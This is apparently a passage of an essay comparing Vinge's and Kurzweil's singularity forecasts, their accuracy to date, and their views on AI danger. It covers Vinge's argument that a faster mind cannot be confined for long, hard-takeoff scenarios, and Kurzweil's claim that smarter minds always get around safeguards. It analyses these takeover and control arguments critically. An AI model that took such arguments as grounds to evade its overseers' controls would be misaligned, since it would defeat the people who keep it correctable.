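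Kurzweil has not changed the dates since. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that he still expected the first milestone around 2029 and the merger of human and artificial intelligence by 2045 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). His statement two months later in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) gives no dates. In it he says that humans created the machines that use language, so these machines are a way "of us expanding who we are".

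Several technology leaders think the singularity is already here. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman have said so, and that Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, dated it to 1 January 2026 in a letter to investors. Stripe's evidence includes a 50 percent rise in new sign-ups compared with the year before. A boom in new businesses is a sign of rapid change, but Vinge's definition required greater-than-human minds.

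Mathematics comes closer to meeting it. As Kahn describes, in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, including some of the field's most famous conjectures. Mathematicians may need months or years to understand the proofs. Machines already do much of what Vinge had in mind in this field, but it is still an open question how soon they will do it across the rest of human thought.

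Vinge's range looks good. The thirty years in his abstract ended in 2023, before any machine was generally superhuman, but he had predicted only that the means to create one would exist by then. If successors to the models of 2023 reach that level, he can fairly claim to have been right. His outer limit of 2030 is still four years away.

The evidence also weighs against Vinge's failure scenarios. Hardware did not level off in the early 2000s. The logarithmic rule is harder to judge, because he never said what units to measure effectiveness in. But software can now settle long-standing problems in mathematics, which does not look like the stagnation he had in mind.

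Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 also looks realistic, though it may turn out to be too late. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by then. Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide its abilities to pass, because instant answers to hard mathematics would show that it wasn't human. By the time it could imitate a person in every respect, it would be far better than the best humans in most fields. His first milestone is therefore closer to Vinge's singularity than the phrase "human level" suggests.

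The 2045 date has less support. The 2024 book reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. Yearly doubling would have produced a gain of more than 200,000 times. So the doubling time has lengthened since 2005, but the original calculation depended on it shrinking. At sixteen months per doubling, thirty doublings take forty years.

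Kurzweil kept the date but changed what it stands for. In 2005 he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In 2024 he described the Singularity as people connecting their brains to computers in the cloud and expanding their minds by a factor of millions. AI's results in mathematics are weak evidence about when this will happen, because it depends on brain implants and nanotechnology as well as software. Faster AI research could speed up both, but medical trials and manufacturing would still take time.

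### Right date, different route

Part of Kurzweil's reasoning for 2029 has not held up, though the date could still be right. He expected effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s and thought engineers would learn from them how to build intelligent machines. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's cognitive computing lab, was even more optimistic at the 2008 summit. He described a simulation of an entire rat brain at a tenth of its natural speed and expected to simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018, but nobody had done so by the end of that year.

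Today's systems came instead from deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of data. The general idea of many simple units whose connections change with experience comes from biology, but engineers built these networks without scanning brains to map them in detail. Kurzweil now keeps a link to his earlier view by describing deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought. The hardware trend has proved much more useful than the other half of his forecast.

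Vinge committed less firmly to a route, so he had less to get wrong. In 1993 he thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building it from nothing, and that the Internet and its users might reach the singularity first, but pure AI has moved faster. He came closer to what happened in 2003, when he suggested that engineers who failed to write a superhuman program might still succeed if they mastered biological models that allowed for the "teaching" of machines.

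## How dangerous it is and whether it can be steered

Vinge and Kurzweil agree about the danger more than their reputations suggest. Both think a general ban on the research would fail and doubt that people can control a mind much more intelligent than their own. Kurzweil is still hopeful because he expects people to become such minds themselves. Vinge wanted the same outcome but did not count on it.

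### Vinge's warnings

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge writes that the time after humans could be "pretty bad". Humanity might die out, and he thinks that may not be the scariest possibility. He asks readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. A superhuman civilization would still have work for minds of roughly human ability, either inside machines or as parts of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might closely resemble people, but with a dedication to one task that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". These minds might be the closest thing to a human being that still existed.

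Vinge saw no way to prevent the singularity by law. Automation gives such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a government that banned the next advance would only ensure that someone else made it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and deeply feared it.

Vinge also doubted that people could control superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines or building rules into them so that people could use their results safely. Vinge replied that people could not confine a much faster mind for long. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the dangerous models. The argument about rules requires only that safety reduces performance somewhat and that buyers or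 armies care more about performance, so it applies even if people can write good rules.

Vinge writes that people can still influence the singularity by setting its "initial conditions", and that some ways of starting it would be less hostile than others. He compares it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and admits that the right nudge may not be clear.

### Intelligence amplification as a safer route

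Vinge explored intelligence amplification, or IA, as a way to steer the singularity. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, portable computer interfaces, and software that would help a group work better than its members could alone. He expected IA to be easier than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a human mind. He hoped it would also be safer, since people would take part in the change.

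By the end of his discussion, Vinge no longer believed IA was clearly safer. He was sure only that these projects deserved consideration and might give people more options. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also argued that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person with "a kernel based on fang and talon". In the version that *Whole Earth Review* printed later in 1993, he omits the reviewer and makes the remark about the elite himself.

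Vinge raised the objection again in the 2002 *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*. When the host, science-fiction editor Gardner Dozois, said he hoped the first superhuman minds would be enhanced humans, Vinge answered that people have "so much bloody baggage" that he wasn't sure whom to trust as an early godlike human. In 2005 he credited the argument to his friend Mike Gannis, who joked that he would trust only himself to go first.

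Vinge called this a valid objection and offered two partial remedies. The first is to strongly encourage public research on IA, since nobody can ban secret military research on it. The second is for as many people as possible to benefit from it, because humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. Both remedies spread power more widely, which helps against a small elite but does not remove the aggression that worried Gannis.

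### Soft and hard takeoffs

In the same September 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished two speeds of transition. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. His examples of the soft kind included Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a book by Moravec. He cited Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" for the hard kind.

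Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff and referred his audience to Kurzweil and Moravec for them. He found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard takeoff, which would resemble an earthquake more than a social change and might be beyond any rational planning. He imagined it as a side effect of an innocent experiment, an accidental marketing coup, or the chaotic end of a military arms race. Much of the contrast between Vinge's wariness and Kurzweil's confidence is therefore about speed, since Vinge was also hopeful about a takeoff at the pace Kurzweil expected.

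Vinge recommended IA partly for this reason. It might not slow the transition, but it could help researchers keep up with events and give them some control. Very large numbers of thoughtful people could also follow events through the Internet and offer advice.

In a March 2008 interview with Orban, Vinge said that most of his friends considered a hard takeoff terribly unlikely. He found it "very scary" but plausible, and again compared it to the rise of humans, saying that even Stone Age hunters must have seemed unnaturally quick to other animals. He also mentioned the Slammer worm, a malicious program that he recalled reaching its accessible targets around the world within about 20 minutes. The worm is weak evidence because it shows only how fast a finished program can spread over a network. A hard takeoff also requires machines to make new discoveries at that speed.

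Kurzweil doubted that there would be a clear moment of takeoff. In the chat, Yudkowsky asked what the two men would say to the first team to build a self-improving AI or an enhanced human. Kurzweil replied that both already existed within narrow limits, and that those limits would gradually widen. His advice to the team was "Respect your elders". Vinge said he found it very hard to give surefire safety advice, but he bet that arms races against the clock would be most likely to end in "hellish disasters".

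Vinge never solved the problem of competition. In 1993 he thought it would defeat any ban, and by 2002 he considered competition under time pressure the most dangerous way to reach the singularity.

### Kurzweil on peril

Kurzweil gives the dangers a whole chapter, "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR". GNR stands for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and by robotics he mainly means strong AI. He had left engineered diseases out of his first book to avoid giving anyone ideas, and critics complained that he ignored the pitfalls of technology. He discussed the risks in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and an early manuscript of it alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who later wrote the *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Kurzweil says that in their debates he is supposed to defend the promise of technology but often spends most of his time agreeing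 with Joy that the dangers are real.

The first danger Kurzweil describes is an engineered virus that spreads easily and kills nearly everyone it infects. The second is a swarm of nanobots, microscopic robots that copy themselves using the carbon in living things. He estimates that all life on Earth contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and one nanobot about 10⁶, so the swarm would need 10³⁹ copies to consume all life. That takes about 130 doublings, or a little over three and a half hours at 100 seconds each, though he expects the robots' slow movement to stretch this to weeks. He calls the third danger, unfriendly strong AI, more compelling still.

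Kurzweil expects each new technology to provide a defense against the previous one. Nanobots would stop engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI would later stop hostile nanobots, but no later technology would stop hostile strong AI. As of late 2026, nobody has built the medical nanobots he was counting on, while AI has advanced very quickly, so strong AI, against which he has no technical defense, may arrive before them.

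Kurzweil rejects broad bans, which he calls relinquishment. Nanotechnology, for example, comes from thousands of separate projects that make things smaller, and he thinks only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop them all. Even that would probably fail, because the work would go underground and the responsible researchers who build defenses would lose access to the tools. He also considers the harm that delay would do to people who are sick or poor.

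He does favor narrow limits:

- Engineers should not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Kurzweil makes exceptions for a defensive "immune system" of nanobots and for space probes.
- Machines that copy themselves should have to get the instructions from a secure central server each time.
- Scientists should not publish the genomes of dangerous pathogens on the Internet.
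- Short, well-defined moratoriums may sometimes be necessary.

Kurzweil's model for a moratorium is the pause in gene-splicing research in the 1970s. Scientists stopped for ten months, agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference and then continued, and Kurzweil reports no accidents in the thirty years that followed. This is stronger evidence against Vinge's fatalism than Vinge allowed for, since he wrote as if any restriction just lets a rival get there first. But an AI company or an army that stopped for good would give up far more than the ten months of work the biologists did.

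The exception for defensive nanobots is less reassuring. In the imaginary dialogue that ends the chapter, Charles Darwin asks what would happen if a hacker changed the nanobots' software so that they copied themselves without end. Kurzweil's character answers that "we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?"

Kurzweil admits that none of these limits would work on strong AI. A more intelligent mind, he argues, will always find a way around measures devised by a less intelligent one, so no protection can be absolute. He considers Yudkowsky's proposals for "friendly AI" useful for discussion but thinks nobody can yet guarantee that an AI will have human values. His own strategy is to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in today's society, hoping that machines that grow out of it will share these values. "If this sounds vague, it is", he writes. He also wants an open market,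 in which AI develops in small steps and each step has to win customers.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard attacked the market proposal in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*. He argued that Kurzweil could hardly have preferred an open market to the government programs that controlled nuclear weapons. In October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy had themselves argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons or the virus, and wanted democratic governments to regulate it and to extend the rules internationally. Kurzweil's own chapter supports the objection. He warns there that people cannot rely on trial and error against risks to human survival, but a market works largely by trial and error, which requires customers to survive a bad product before they can reject it.

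### Does descent secure goodwill?

Kurzweil's confidence depends mostly on his claim that people and machines will merge. He expects nanobots in the brain's blood vessels to connect people to nonbiological intelligence, which will grow until it makes up most of their minds. AI will reflect human values, he writes, "because it will be us". In the chat he twice said it would not be "an alien invasion".

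Kurzweil also thought that superintelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who decline to merge, able to meet all their needs with a trivial part of their capacity, and that they would honor their forebears. Vinge called this one of the more plausible scenarios, and a relatively happy one. He had described almost the same thing in 1993, when he imagined humans becoming their own successors while those who stayed behind seemed to be "masters of godlike slaves". But Vinge had introduced it as what people might ask for if they could have their most extravagant hopes, while Kurzweil expected it to happen.

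Dozois asked why such superior beings should bother. Vinge quoted an answer he had heard from Yudkowsky, that they were "designed originally to like us". Kurzweil said that they would want to preserve knowledge of their origins, at least for a while, just as people value things from their past. Dozois pointed out that some people care nothing for their heritage and that others have used great power with deliberate malice. Kurzweil replied that the more thoughtful parts of civilization were more likely to create these minds, because the thoughtless parts would lack the capacity to do so. Vinge joked that it might be too late to announce a sympathy for animal rights. He added that he was not convinced any particular scenario was the most likely.

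Yudkowsky relies on engineers designing a machine to like people, while Kurzweil relies on the machine's descent from humans. Its ancestry doesn't matter if the design succeeds, and isn't enough to make the machine kind if the design fails. Kurzweil's chapter gives Stalin's tanks and Hitler's trains as examples of technology that amplified human destructiveness, and the people who used them were as human as their victims. Descent from humans might give a machine human values, but those include cruelty and indifference as well as tolerance. Kindness would take the machine little effort, but that doesn't give it a motive to be kind.

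Merging better protects the people who do it, as long as they remain themselves, which Vinge doubted. He argued in 1993 that an immortal mind would have to keep growing, since after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would be more like a repeating tape than a person. But when it had become great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" If someone might lose sympathy with their own earlier self, a superintelligence could certainly lose it with its distant ancestors. Kurzweil concedes something similar about a later, postbiological era, in which he can only hope that human values will remain influential.

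The merger also has to happen in time. In 2005 Kurzweil expected people to have software running in their bodies and brains by the 2020s, at about the time strong AI would arrive. AI is now far ahead of brain implants, which leaves a period when very capable machines exist and hardly anyone has merged with them. During that period, whether the machines treat people well depends on how companies train them.

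Vinge mentioned one reason a superintelligence might be kind to humans even if it were not descended from them. It might follow I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. A superintelligence might find this sensible if it expected something still greater to come along. Vinge thought the idea was wonderful but found its practical benefit hard to explain, and most of his friends did not believe it.

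When asked in the chat whether good or bad outcomes were more likely, Vinge said he was "inclined toward the optimistic". Kurzweil noted that technology had advanced smoothly through wars and depressions and that few people would choose to live two hundred years ago. Vinge agreed that history had moved toward the good but suspected this might be blind luck. Only people whose civilization survived can look back, so they will always see a record of survival. That record can hide serious danger, as in the cold war. According to Kurzweil's chapter, President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between a third and a half.

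### Singularity University and the 2012 Summit

Kurzweil and a group that included the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in September 2008. The school rented space at NASA's Ames Research Center in California to teach graduate students and executives about fast-moving technologies (NASA, 2009). Vinge gave a guest talk there in 2012, "Group Minds", which he lists among his nonfiction without mentioning any other connection to the school. A version of Wikipedia's *Singularity University* from about that time lists more than thirty faculty members and advisers, but not Vinge.

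Vinge used "group minds" to mean large numbers of people who think together with the help of computers and networks. Brad Templeton, who taught at the university and hosted the visit, wrote in *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds* that Vinge considered this path to the singularity "more probably benign", but Vinge did not think it was safe. He warned that companies could abuse such systems, that people might hand over their moral responsibility to them, and that a government could encourage a nationalistic group mind and then lose control of it. He also worried about vandals, because breaking things is easier than making them. He said that ten years earlier he would probably have expected vandals to cripple something like Wikipedia, but that its success so far had impressed him.

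A different organization, the Singularity Institute, organized the Singularity Summits, where Vinge and Kurzweil both spoke in 2008. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* credits Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as co-founders of the conference. Singularity University (2012) announced in December 2012 that it had bought the Summit, shortly after Vinge spoke at the Summit again.

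In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) considered which kind of superhuman intelligence might come first. He said that first movers in biology have done terrible things to their potential competitors, but he did not expect that this time. He saw a good chance that the first mover would be humanity plus the Internet. The world already had "seven billion machines that can pass the Turing Test", and hundreds of millions of these people were online. In one game, players without biological training were better than trained molecular biologists at predicting how proteins fold. Volunteers had also finished some analyses of large data sets in about 100 hours, though the organizers had expected them to take a year. Vinge thought this first mover could guide whatever came next because it would be "profoundly human".

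Here Vinge treated human nature as a source of safety, although seven years earlier he had accepted it as a reason to fear IA. He could defend both positions, since a crowd can restrain its worst members but nobody restrains a single enhanced person. But crowds can be dangerous too, as his own warning about nationalism shows. When an audience member asked how the group mind would reduce the other risks, he was tempted not to answer, and said that people needed something as smart as the group mind to work it out. Because AI is ahead of group minds, the group mind he hoped for may arrive too late to guide it.

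The path that scared Vinge most was "digital Gaia", a world in which almost every object contains a small networked computer. Each device could identify and locate itself and communicate with its neighbors, and many could sense or move things. None would need to be very intelligent. Vinge said that people today know what will happen when they drop a pen, and they know that the doors at the end of the room will still be there later. He feared that in a world of networked objects, reality would have "all the firm respectable stability that we currently associate with financial markets". He said he had no idea how to cure the markets and even less idea what to do about digital Gaia.

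There is little sign that sharing stages with Kurzweil changed Vinge's view. He did become more hopeful about people and networks, but he had already proposed the Internet as a path in 1993 and recommended humanity's collective wisdom in 2005. In the March 2008 interview, before Singularity University existed, he argued that the Internet and free markets were the best way to draw on that wisdom. The change of mind he described in "Group Minds" came from watching Wikipedia. At the 2012 Summit he praised the progress of classical AI, including a project that Kurzweil had outlined there. He then said he still thought that people today would not be able to understand the future even if a friend could visit it and report back, a claim that had always bothered some of his listeners.
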